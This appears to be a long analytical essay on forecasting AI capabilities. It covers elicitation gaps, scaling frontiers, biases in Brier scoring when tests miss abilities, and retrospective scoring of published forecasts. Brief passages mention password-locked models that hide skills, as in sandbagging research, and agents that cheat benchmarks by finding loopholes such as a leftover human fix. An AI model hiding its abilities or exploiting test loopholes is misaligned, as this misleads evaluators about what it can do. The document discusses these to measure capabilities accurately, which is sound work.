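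An ability that nobody has deliberately hidden may be harder to elicit than one that has been locked behind a password. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do each task well before locking them, so the skill was probably easy to recover. In a small experiment with models locked from the start of their training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. Fine-tuning also can't be used to estimate how much a new tool or scaffold would add.

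### A boundary drawn from thousands of models

Forecasters who can't fine-tune a model can look at what people have achieved with comparable ones. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high the best models score for a given amount of pre-training compute. They collected results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others on the same six benchmarks. Many of the models share a pre-trained base and differ only in their post-training.

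They fitted this curve for each benchmark:

q(z) = y₀ + L · σ(a + βz)

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of pre-training compute in FLOPs (arithmetic operations), and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the time-horizon formula. The curve starts near y₀ and can rise by at most L. The values a and β set where the curve rises and how steeply. β can't be negative, so more compute never lowers the estimate.

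An ordinary fit would run through the middle of the scores. To push the curve towards the top, Zhang and colleagues penalised it much more for being too low than for being too high. If u is a model's score minus the height of the curve, the penalty is:

ℓ(u) = (1/κ) · log(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1) · u

They set τ at 0.98 and κ at 50, so a model 10 points above the curve adds about 0.098 to the total penalty, compared with about 0.002 for a model 10 points below. About 2% of models end up above the curve. They avoided the single best score because unusual results are common in every family of models.

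At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the curve gives 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and 42% on GPQA (the set of hard science questions). A forecaster could compare these figures with a new model's scores at release. If the model used 10²⁴ FLOPs and scored 40% on the hard maths problems, the 14-point gap would suggest that better post-training could raise its score. The gap wouldn't prove this, because the model's pre-training might have been worse than that of the models near the curve.

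Zhang and colleagues checked whether the curve holds for later models. They divided the models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%, so up to 4% could have beaten the curve, twice as many as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

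The old curves still mostly stayed above the best scores from the newly tested models, which date from April 2024 to March 2026. The main exception was hard maths, where the new models with the most compute kept beating the old curve. IFEval was a smaller exception.

In a separate calculation, the estimated attainable score on the hard maths problems for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. These figures are for a model size rather than a single checkpoint, so the gains include better pre-training as well as better post-training. Even so, treating the early maths figure as a limit on what small models could do would have been badly wrong.

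The results also suggest where to expect later gains. Base models scored close to the curve on tests of knowledge but far below it on hard maths and instruction-following, so post-training had more to add there.

A forecaster using the curve also needs an estimate of pre-training compute, which developers often don't publish. Every model went through one standard test procedure, so the curve reflects differences in post-training but none of the gains from a better scaffold. Zhang and colleagues say the true boundary could be higher if their data contain too few examples of some successful method.

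### Clues in tasks that models already solve

Once several models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, AISI and other groups, tests whether the models' transcripts, the full records of how they worked on each task, still show this.

The study grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to make predictions about the next. A task counted as easy if the three best earlier models had all solved it. Given only correct solutions to easy tasks, the prediction methods estimated each new model's ability on the remaining, harder tasks. The study measured that ability with item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

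In the best method, a language model compared pairs of transcripts and judged which came from the more capable system. The researchers then used earlier models of known ability to convert these judgements into a prediction. Across 16 new models, the average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the earlier ones. That baseline is easy to beat when models are improving. The advantage was statistically significant only for coding and cybersecurity, not for maths or science.

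How a model solved a task mattered more than the length or style of its answer. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning from coding transcripts, the error rose from 0.18 to 0.62. Many developers hide this reasoning from outsiders. Even with reasoning hidden for every model, the method beat the baseline on coding for all six closed models in the study, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

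The method failed on models trained to reason at length, which first appeared among the study's new models in early 2025. The judge could compare them only with earlier models that lacked this training, and it underestimated the maths ability of the five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Its typical error in the main test was about 0.5 (the square root of 0.26). Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts reduced the squared error by only about half. Like the curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted, the method was calibrated on earlier successes, and a new way of training changed what those successes implied.

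The method is also limited to predicting how a model would do on harder tasks in the same kind of test, not the most it could do. If a harness lowers every model's score on the hard tasks, an accurate prediction of those scores will underestimate what the models can do by the same amount.

### Lower bounds, upper bounds and best guesses

An upper bound on the ceiling has to cover every permitted method, including those nobody has tried. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* describes developers' own evaluations as lower bounds, because an outsider with a better harness or more computing power can exceed them. It adds that elicitation limits the risk only under strong assumptions.

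*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* uses "upper bound" for the best that agents can achieve under favourable conditions, such as having a person clear obstacles for them. It argues that such results deserve attention because abilities that first appear under those conditions may soon become widespread. The term can be confusing, because any result an agent has achieved is a lower bound on the best possible result, since another team may do better.

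By this standard, fine-tuning and METR's procedure give better lower bounds, as long as testers rerun the failures they correct and keep answers out of the training examples. METR's safety margin and the curve from Zhang and colleagues are best guesses, which can be too high or too low for a particular model. The transcript method also gives a best guess, but of a score on a particular kind of test.

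A better lower bound can settle some predictions early. If a tester's improved agent passes 50% at release, a prediction that the model can pass 50% is already right. If the agent reaches 45%, the prediction is still open, and a forecaster has to judge how likely another 5 points are. The tester's notes are more useful for that than the score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks developers to publish their results as lower bounds and to disclose the test conditions, which would show a forecaster what nobody has tried yet.

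## How weak elicitation distorts a forecaster's record

Judges usually have to score a prediction before anyone knows how far a model's results will rise. Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.8 that a new model can pass 50% on some benchmark, and Ben gives 0.3. A release test puts the model at 41%, so the judge resolves the question "no". Eight months later somebody builds a better scaffold, and the same checkpoint reaches 57%. The Brier scores depend on which result the judge uses:

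| | "No" at release | "Yes" later |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.8) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Ben (0.3) | 0.09 | 0.49 |

Flips like this don't even out over a long record, because after weak release tests nearly all of them go from "no" to "yes".

### The report that scores best

Let p be the probability that the model can pass 50% with the methods the question permits, and let m be the release test's missed-detection rate. Assume for now that a model without the ability never passes. The judge then records a "yes" only if the model has the ability and the test detects it, so the probability of a recorded "yes" is:

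r = p(1 − m)

A forecaster who reports q can expect a Brier score of:

r(1 − q)² + (1 − r)q² = (q − r)² + r(1 − r)

The forecaster can't change r(1 − r). The other term, (q − r)², is zero when q equals r, so the best-scoring report is r = p(1 − m), not p.

If a forecaster correctly believes that p is 0.6, and m is 0.4 for the test, the best report is 0.36, which scores 0.2304 on average. The honest report of 0.6 scores 0.288, which is 0.0576 worse per question. In general, the honest report scores worse by (pm)². When m is 0.4, even a forecaster who is certain that the model can pass would get the best average score by reporting 0.6.

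A forecaster who learns from past resolutions that new models tend to fall short will drift towards 0.36 without trying to game the rule. If the question is about the release score, 0.36 is the right answer. But the record misleads readers who take it as evidence of who understands what models can do. Scored against the model's real ability, the honest forecaster would average 0.24 and the one who said 0.36 would average 0.2976.

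A longer record makes the mistake look more convincing. The honest forecaster has about an 82% chance of scoring worse than the one who always says 0.36 over 16 independent questions like this one, and about a 97% chance over 64.

When two forecasters disagree, the one with the higher forecast has the better expected score only if r is above the midpoint of their forecasts. The midpoint for Ana and Ben is 0.55. If p is 0.6, Ana should have the better expected score, but a missed-detection rate of just over 8% is enough to give Ben the better one.

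Weather forecasters have a similar problem, since a tornado that crosses empty country may never enter the records. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, showed that when observations contain errors, proper scoring rules, which normally reward honest reports, favour good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. He also found that scores vary with the quality of the observations, which can hide real changes in skill. If testers improved and m fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the honest forecaster's average score would fall from 0.288 to 0.252 without any gain in skill.

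The quality of testing also differs between subjects. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking when forecasts are scored against observations with different amounts of noise. Someone who mostly forecasts cybersecurity, where low token caps hide a lot of ability, shouldn't be ranked without a correction against someone who forecasts tests where models' scores have already levelled off.

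Ordinary mistakes in resolving questions have a much smaller effect than missed detections. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an expert checked 100 questions that an automated system had resolved and found one wrong "yes", one wrong "no" and two questions that the system should have cancelled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an error rate of 1 to 5% for another automated method. With errors of 1% in each direction, the best report for a forecaster who believes 0.6 is 0.598, so there is almost no incentive to misreport. Missed detections could be far more common, and they all bias results in the same direction.

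Judges who resolve questions from academic papers may add to the error. Gringras and Salahshoor use the term "publication elicitation gap" for the elicitation gap in the literature, which publication delays, limited access to models and incomplete reporting can all affect.

### A correction from machine learning

Programs that learn from labelled examples face the same difficulty when some labels are wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues showed how to adjust the penalty for a wrong answer so that, on average, it equals the penalty under correct labels. Their formula has a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, and setting the rate of false passes to zero gives the version needed here.

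Let L(q, y) be the penalty for report q when the true outcome is y, where 1 means "yes" and 0 means "no". The corrected penalties are:

- for an observed "yes": [L(q, 1) − m · L(q, 0)] / (1 − m)
- for an observed "no": L(q, 0)

The proof has two cases. If the model lacks the ability, the test always gives "no" and the forecaster receives L(q, 0), which is correct. If the model has the ability, the test gives "yes" with probability 1 − m and "no" with probability m, so the average penalty is:

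(1 − m) · [L(q, 1) − m · L(q, 0)] / (1 − m) + m · L(q, 0) = L(q, 1)

This is also correct. The corrected score is therefore unbiased, meaning that it equals the true score on average, whatever the forecaster reported.

If Ana gives a probability of 0.8 that a model has an ability, her Brier penalty is 0.04 if it does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Suppose the chance m that the test misses a real ability is 0.4. Her corrected score is then (0.04 − 0.4 × 0.64) / 0.6 = −0.36 when the test shows the ability and 0.64 when it doesn't. The negative score offsets the penalties she gets when the model has the ability but the test fails to show it. If the model has the ability, she averages 0.6 × (−0.36) + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.04, the same penalty she would get if the truth were known.

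With p at 0.6, the average scores are:

| | Against the truth | Release test, uncorrected | Release test, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.8) | 0.28 | 0.424 | 0.28 |
| Ben (0.3) | 0.33 | 0.234 | 0.33 |

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) applies the correction to forecasters and proves that honest reports still score best. Ferro had already developed similar corrections for weather forecasts. The work closest to the problem of missed detections is on missing labels, such as when a photograph of a dog lacks the tag "dog". *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) treats this as a special case in which true labels can be missing but false ones are never added.

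The correction makes scores noisier because it widens the difference between the penalties for "yes" and "no" by a factor of 1/(1 − m). For Ana the difference grows from 0.6 to 1.0, so the variance of her score rises by a factor of about 2.8. Liu and Chen give the general formula, which has the square of 1 minus the sum of the two error rates in the denominator. A test that misses most abilities therefore produces very noisy corrected scores.

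The extra noise matters because Ana's real lead over Ben is only 0.05 per question. If judges knew the truth, they would need about 380 independent questions before that lead reached twice its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the average). With corrected release scores, they would need about 1,020. With uncorrected scores, Ben's undeserved lead of 0.19 would reach the same threshold after only 26. A forecaster's record is rarely long enough for corrected scores to identify the better forecaster, but it can easily include 26 questions.

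Wrong labels are easier for machine-learning researchers to handle than for forecasters, because the researchers can average over far more examples. Natarajan and colleagues corrupted 40% of the labels in an artificial dataset and still reached over 88% accuracy.

*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) describes a less noisy correction, though it has a serious flaw for this purpose. The correction averages the scores for each possible true outcome, weighted by how likely that outcome is given the observation. With a base rate of 0.6 and m at 0.4, a recorded "no" leaves a 37.5% chance that the model has the ability. Ana would receive 0.375 × 0.04 + 0.625 × 0.64 = 0.415 after a "no" and 0.04 after a "yes". Her average is still 0.28, and the variance is far lower.

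Their proof applies to a given forecast and requires the judge to know the distribution of the truth. Suppose a judge instead used a base rate of 0.6 for every question. A perfect forecaster, who said 1 for every capable model and 0 for every other, would average 0.30, while someone who always said 0.6 would average 0.24. The method of Natarajan and colleagues correctly gives the perfect forecaster an average of 0.

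### Guessing the missed-detection rate

Both corrections need a value for m, and nobody publishes one for release tests. If the judge uses a guess, written m̂, in the first correction, the report that scores best becomes:

p(1 − m) / (1 − m̂)

When p is 0.6 and the true m is 0.4, the best report is 0.45 if the judge guesses that m is 0.2. If the judge guesses 0.5, the best report rises to 0.72, so the correction rewards exaggeration. Ana scores better than Ben only if the judge's guess is above about 0.35, so their ranking depends on the judge's opinion of the tests.

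*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a project in which people predicted whether research findings would hold up when repeated, and it tests this kind of scoring. The remaining challenge, according to the paper, is to find a stand-in for the truth with known error rates. *Incorporating misclassification error in skill assessment* suggests estimating those rates from gold-standard data or expert opinion.

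For capability tests, the nearest thing to gold-standard data is a retest with much better elicitation. If 100 questions resolved, 36 "yes" and 64 "no", a strong team might retest 32 randomly chosen "no" cases and find that 12 of those models pass. That suggests about 24 misses among all 64 "no" cases, so m is about 24 / (36 + 24), or 0.4. Random sampling leaves a range of roughly 0.31 to 0.47 for m, which is too wide to settle whether Ana or Ben is ahead. The strong team will also miss some abilities, so the estimate is probably too low.

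Liu and Chen show how to estimate error rates without gold-standard data. They compare how often one report is "yes", how often two reports on the same question are both "yes", and how often three are. With enough questions, these frequencies determine the error rates, provided the judge knows whether the true answer is more often "yes" or "no". The errors must also be independent. If three laboratories all stop a model after 2.5 million tokens, they would miss the same long tasks, and because their reports would agree, the method would wrongly rate their tests as accurate.

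The rate also varies between questions. A model that could reach 95% will probably pass a 50% threshold even with a poor scaffold, but one that could reach 52% will often fail. Applying the same m to both overcorrects the first case and undercorrects the second. An average rate could still be useful if misses were unrelated to the forecasts. But forecasters tend to give middling probabilities when they think a model is only just capable, and those are the questions that tests tend to get wrong.

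### Effects on trend lines

Many forecasters extend a line through past release scores. Suppose the capability ceiling of the best models rises by 10 points a year. The table shows the release scores we would see if the elicitation gap stayed at 15 points, and if it shrank from 20 points to 5 as testers improved.

| Year | Capability ceiling | Release score, constant gap | Release score, shrinking gap |
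|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 60% | 45% | 50% |
| 3 | 70% | 55% | 65% |

A constant gap between the release score and the ceiling lowers the release-score trend without changing its slope. If the gap is 15 points and both scores rise 10 points a year, the release score reaches 50% a year and a half after the ceiling does. A forecaster who learns this delay can predict release scores well and still be wrong every year about what the models can do.

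A shrinking elicitation gap makes the trend in release scores steeper. Release scores rise by 15 points a year, but only 10 of those points come from better models. The other 5 come from the shrinking gap and stop once it has closed. A forecaster who extends the trend would be exactly right through year 3 but would predict 95% for year 5, when the ceiling is 90%.

Weak elicitation multiplies the measured time horizon by some fraction. Suppose the true horizon doubles every six months and so grows fourfold in a year. If release tests capture an eighth of it at the start of the year and a quarter at the end, the measured horizon grows eightfold. That is three doublings in 12 months, so the doubling time appears to be four months.

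The gap can also widen, which flattens the line, for example when testers keep a fixed token budget that newer models outgrow.

A change in evaluation procedure can also distort a trend line. Epoch AI's scaffold upgrade in February 2026 raised the scores of the models Epoch reran. A single line through old scores for older models and new scores for recent ones would make the upgrade look like faster progress.

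### One scaffold can flip many resolutions

Suppose Ana gives a probability of 0.8 and Ben 0.3 on each of 20 questions about different models passing various benchmarks. All 20 resolve "no" based on tests at release, so Ana's average Brier score is 0.64 and Ben's is 0.09, where lower is better. Then one team publishes a scaffold that works on most of the models, and 12 answers change to "yes". Ana's average falls to 0.28 and Ben's rises to 0.33. The 12 changes that put Ana ahead all came from that one scaffold, so they are not independent results.

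If every pair of questions has a correlation of ρ, the information in n questions is about the same as in this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 20 questions are worth 20 / 6.7, or about 3, independent questions. Two hundred of the same kind would be worth about 3.3, and no number of them could be worth more than 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3. Separating Ana from Ben takes 1,020 independent questions, so a record built on one family of benchmarks might never do it.

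The correction for missed detections doesn't solve this, because it is right on average over possible histories, including those in which nobody built the scaffold, while a forecaster's record comes from the one history that happened.

When many questions share a cause, a forecaster can also gain by betting on one outcome. Paleka and colleagues describe forecasters who answer many questions about 2025 before the 2024 US presidential election. A forecaster who assumes one winner and makes every answer fit has a good chance of the best record, though an honest forecaster would average over both possible results. Paleka and colleagues also cite the winner of a forecasting contest, who said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

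A new scaffold could have the same effect as the election. Suppose one has a 50% chance of appearing before the judge resolves the questions. If it appears, 70% of the questions resolve "yes"; otherwise, 10% do. The honest forecaster gives every question a probability of 0.4, and the bold one gives every question 0.7.

| | Scaffold appears | No scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (0.4) | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
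| Bold (0.7) | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

A forecaster who bets heavily on the scaffold does worse on average but finishes ahead half the time. In a contest with many forecasters, the winner will often be someone who made such a bet and happened to be right. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top performer's skill is then likely to look greater than it is.

One recommendation is to test forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date. Changing only the resolution dates isn't enough, because all the forecasts could still depend on one unknown event. For capability questions, this would mean comparing forecasts made before several different changes in elicitation, rather than counting later resolutions of the same forecasts as new evidence.

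### When the best score is too high

Waiting for the best published score reduces missed detections, but it introduces false passes, in which a model appears to have an ability it lacks. The simplest cause is luck. Suppose a model has a 48% chance of solving each of 500 tasks. In a single run, it has about a 17% chance of solving more than half of them. If a team makes ten independent runs and publishes the best, the published score has about an 85% chance of being above 50%.

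A team that chooses the best of ten complete runs is using the answer key to choose, so its next run should fall back to about 48%. If a scaffold instead writes ten answers to each task and chooses one without seeing the answer key, the higher score is real, because a user could run that scaffold and get the same benefit.

Real runs usually aren't fully independent, because the model fails the same hard tasks each time, so choosing among them has a smaller effect than this calculation gives. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated the reduction for developers who privately test several versions of a model and submit the best one. They used 27 versions as their reference because Meta had tested that many variants of Llama 4 before one release. Across the levels of similarity they considered, 27 related versions required as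 large a lead over a competitor as 5 to 19 independent tries would.

The answer depends on how closely the versions' scores move together, which outsiders can't see. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of one small model and measured this on two tests, MMLU with 14,042 questions and GSM8K with 1,319. The correlation between versions was 0.90 when they pooled all the answers, but 0.46 for the equal-weighted average of the two tests, which the leaderboard uses to rank models. GSM8K's small size makes its score more subject to chance, and it accounted for 91% of the variation in that average. Resampling whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions raised the correlation to 0.92, so even the researchers who own the models would have to choose an assumption.

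Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions a published lead could survive at each level of correlation. They don't estimate how many a developer actually tried. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, they checked 394 claims that one model was better than the next in the ranking. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to rule out chance even if nobody had selected among versions. The higher-ranked model may still have been better, but a question about which of two neighbouring models will rank higher may resolve mostly on luck.

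Experiments on a live leaderboard support the same conclusion. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and it let some companies test several models privately and publish only one score. In simulations, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. In a test on the leaderboard itself, it also found that entering several versions could give a developer an advantage even when the versions were identical. Some of a company's gain from testing many versions may still be real, because it can release the best one, but the scores of identical versions can differ only by luck.

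Yang and Chen's calculation applies to a fixed set of versions. It doesn't cover tuning to the test, where a developer creates new versions in response to earlier benchmark results. Tuning can inflate a score far more than luck can. In an extreme case, the hand-made ARC-AGI-3 harness did almost perfectly on a familiar game and failed completely on an unfamiliar one. A second run on the same tasks would repeat the inflated score, so testers need new tasks to detect the inflation.

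Repeated runs also don't reveal contamination, in which the answers reach the model before or during the test. Unless somebody fine-tunes a checkpoint, its training data doesn't change after release, but an agent with web access can look up answers published since then, a problem for late scoring that tests at release largely avoid.

Cheating becomes more likely with more attempts. If an agent has a 2% chance per attempt of finding a loophole, such as a copy of the human fix left in a project's history, it has about a 64% chance of finding it at least once in 50 attempts. A score obtained through one exploit could become the best published score and remain so until somebody reads the transcript.

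Let e be the probability of a false pass, with m as before. The probability of a recorded "yes", and so the report that scores best, is now:

r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)e

The full version of the correction by Natarajan and colleagues handles both errors:

- for an observed "yes": [(1 − e) · L(q, 1) − m · L(q, 0)] / (1 − m − e)
- for an observed "no": [(1 − m) · L(q, 0) − e · L(q, 1)] / (1 − m − e)

It works only if m and e add up to less than 1. Liu and Chen show that when the two rates add up to 1, the test result carries no information about the truth.

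The two errors don't simply cancel. Suppose a judge scores late, with m down to 0.1 and e up to 0.15. A forecaster who believes 0.6 gets the best expected score by reporting 0.6, so the record is fair for that question. But a forecaster who believes 0.2 does best to report 0.30, and one who believes 0.9 does best to report 0.825. Late scoring with these error rates therefore rewards forecasters who avoid confident answers in either direction, whereas early scoring rewards those who expect weak tests.

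## Past forecasts scored under different elicitation

Ana and Ben are invented, but published forecasts have the same problem. Four of them, made between 2021 and 2026, are specific enough to score under more than one reading. For some, the choice of reading matters more than the forecaster's error.

### Three benchmarks at the start of 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast what the best agents would score in January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting code, and a score of 1 means matching human experts.

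They got from a date to a score in two steps. First, they fitted a straight line to the models that led the field when they came out. Here x is the release date and z is the model's Elo rating, its score from the votes on Chatbot Arena:

z = c · x + d

Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from the rating to the benchmark score y, using every model they had data for:

y = σ(e · z + f)

The forecasting method uses the line to convert a future date into a rating, then the curve to convert that rating into a score. On past results for 38 models, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that went straight from date to score.

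They used only scores from their own simple scaffold for the low-elicitation forecast, and added public leaderboard scores for the high-elicitation forecast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* lists the best reported scores at the end of 2025, along with the median forecasts from a survey of 421 people about the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Low-elicitation forecast | High-elicitation forecast | Survey median | Best reported score, end of 2025 |
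|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the two forecasts were 33 points apart. The high one missed by 6 points, which is less than the method's typical past error.

The 80.9% score can't show whether the low forecast of 54% was accurate. A fair test would run the same simple scaffold, with its limit of 50 messages, on the best model available in January 2026. If the 29-point gap seen with Claude 3.5 Sonnet had persisted, that run would have scored about 52%, and the forecast would have been almost exact. But METR's later comparisons suggest that developers have trained much of the benefit of a good scaffold into their models, so the gap had probably shrunk and the forecast was probably too low. Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves mostly to models from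 before reasoning training became common, and they warned that progress could be faster than they predicted.

Flaws in SWE-bench Verified could explain the 6-point miss. If 5 to 10% of the tasks have errors that make them impossible to pass, a score of 80.9% on the whole set equals 85 to 90% on the sound tasks, a range that includes the forecast of 87%. The S-shaped curve did not allow for such errors, because its upper limit was 100%.

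Epoch AI doubts that the flaws held scores down to 80%. The models it had run had together solved 87% of the tasks, so the best system still had room to gain about 6 points. However, that 87% pools many attempts, and some of the successes were probably lucky. The flaws matter more for another of the forecasts, that the best agents would reach 90% around March 2026. To reach 90%, one agent would have had to solve more tasks than all the models Epoch had run combined.

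On Cybench, by contrast, the best score was 16 points above the high forecast and 27 above the low one. It comes from Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after the forecast. According to Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter of the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, Anthropic ran only 39 of the 40 tasks and the model solved 32 of them. Counting the missing task as a failure would lower the score to 80%, still well above both forecasts.

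New models probably explain most of this miss, because the public scaffolds of early 2025 had added only 11 points to the forecast. But few people had tried hard on Cybench by then, and AISI found that larger budgets began to help on cybersecurity tasks only around November 2025, so some of the 16 points may come from elicitation that only worked on newer models. Running Opus 4.5 with the 2025 scaffold would show how much of the miss came from new models and how much from elicitation.

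Many people in the survey also underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Their forecasts were therefore predictions of what companies would report as well as what models could do.

The RE-Bench forecast had no high-elicitation version because METR, which supplied the data, said it hadn't put much effort into elicitation. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.13, but on only five of the seven problems. Even if it had scored 0 on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, above the forecast of 0.73. To match the human experts across all seven, it would have needed to average about 0.68 on those two. Pimpale and colleagues expected agents to match the experts around December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033.

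Epoch AI thinks Opus 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 might have scored higher than Gemini if anyone had tested them. If so, the survey's forecast of 1.1, which looks nearly exact against the recorded 1.13, was too low.

### The MATH test in 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned forecasts of the best score on MATH, a set of about 12,000 competition problems for middle and high school students. The best result at the time was 6.9%. Paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%, far out in the tail of the forecasters' distribution.

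The 50.3% came from Minerva, the version of Google's PaLM model with extra training on scientific text. Its developers published the result on the day the question closed. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) reports enough scores to separate the parts of the gain.

| What counts | Score | Error of the 12.7% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier published record | 6.9% | 5.8 points too high |
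| PaLM 540B, one answer | 8.8% | 3.9 points too high |
| OpenAI's davinci-002, one answer | 19.1% | 6.4 points too low |
| Minerva 540B, one answer | 33.6% | 20.9 points too low |
| Minerva 540B, most common of 64 answers | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |

The Minerva team tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's newest public model, with the same prompt they used for Minerva. Customers could therefore already use a model that beat the forecast, although the published record was below the forecast. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic.

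Majority voting, which submits the model's most common answer to each problem, accounts for 16.7 points of the 37.6-point miss. It works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually few ways to get it right. The gain is genuine because the vote doesn't use the answer key. The other 20.9 points remain even when the model answers each problem only once.

Whether those 20.9 points came from elicitation depends on how much fine-tuning a forecasting question allows. PaLM alone scored below the forecast. Lewkowycz and colleagues then trained the 540-billion-parameter version on 26 billion more tokens to make Minerva, which raised the score to 33.6%. Better elicitation explains the whole miss if that training counts as elicitation, but less than half of it if the training makes Minerva a new model.

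The share of the gain due to elicitation also depends on which step is counted first. Voting multiplied the scores of the three sizes of Minerva by 1.8, 1.6 and 1.5, with the smallest factor for the largest model. If voting had helped PaLM by a similar factor, PaLM's score would have risen from 8.8% to between 13 and 16%, a gain of 4 to 7 points. Voting added 17 points when it was applied after the extra training.

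The forecasters in 2021 also lacked some of the methods, since majority voting and chain-of-thought prompting both appeared in papers dated 2022. To expect 50%, a forecaster would have had to predict new techniques as well as better models.

Hypermind's software might also be partly responsible, since it limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, wrote that he would probably have given more weight to high scores without that limit, but he still thought it about 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast for 2026 with no such limit. The June 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

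Forecasts improved in the next round. The best score for June 2023 was 69.6%, which Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) puts at the 41st percentile of his July 2022 prediction. He had listed likely sources of improvement, including bigger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and most of them happened. He guessed that about 8 points came from fine-tuning GPT-4 on separated solution steps, which the researchers had done only to make the steps easier to read.

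That result also depended on the rules about permitted methods. The same researchers had a better system, which used a verifier to choose among answers and improved performance by about 10%, but Steinhardt excluded it because its training used data that the question didn't allow. A few weeks later, another team reported 84.3% with GPT-4 and a tool for running code. A reader asked whether this should count, since the text of the question on the forecasting site Metaculus didn't seem to forbid it. Someone involved in making the test replied that it was always meant to be taken without a calculator, because a student with one can solve many problems by trying a thousand options. The same model family therefore scored about 70%, about 80% or 84%, depending on which methods were allowed.

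Steinhardt noticed that several known techniques would probably have raised GPT-4's score on a second benchmark, MMLU. Nobody had written up a formal test of them, so they did not affect the resolution.

### Virologists and the year 2030

The third forecast was off by years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters about the risks of language models. One question asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median answer was after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

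Later elicitation can't make these forecasts correct, because a better setup could only move the date earlier, perhaps by showing that an earlier model could already match the virologists. One chart in the study refers to AI "outperforming" the top team, while the text says o3 "matched" it. Requiring AI to outperform the team would hardly delay the date by five years.

There is little evidence on whether a model available during the survey was already close to matching the best team. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025), a summary of a talk, reports that GPT-4o matched the median virologist on the same test. If that applies to the version OpenAI released in May 2024, a public model did as well as a typical virologist nearly a year before o3 matched the best team. Respondents who knew this would then have been expecting the step from a typical virologist to the best team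 to take more than five years.

But matching one median virologist is much easier than matching the best of five teams. The summary omits when Cai's group tested GPT-4o and how hard the group tried to get a good score, so readers can't tell how well GPT-4o could have done with web search, many attempts or fine-tuning on laboratory problems. Most of the progress between the two models probably came from o3's training in reasoning. If o3 shares its pre-training with GPT-4o, which outsiders dispute, that progress could count as elicitation of GPT-4o under a forecasting question that allowed heavy post-training.

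According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the study's summary, the researchers ran their comparison with human virologists because of what the survey had found. Respondents therefore probably had to guess how well the best team would do as well as how fast AI would improve. Someone who judged AI progress accurately could still have gotten the date wrong by overestimating the virologists.

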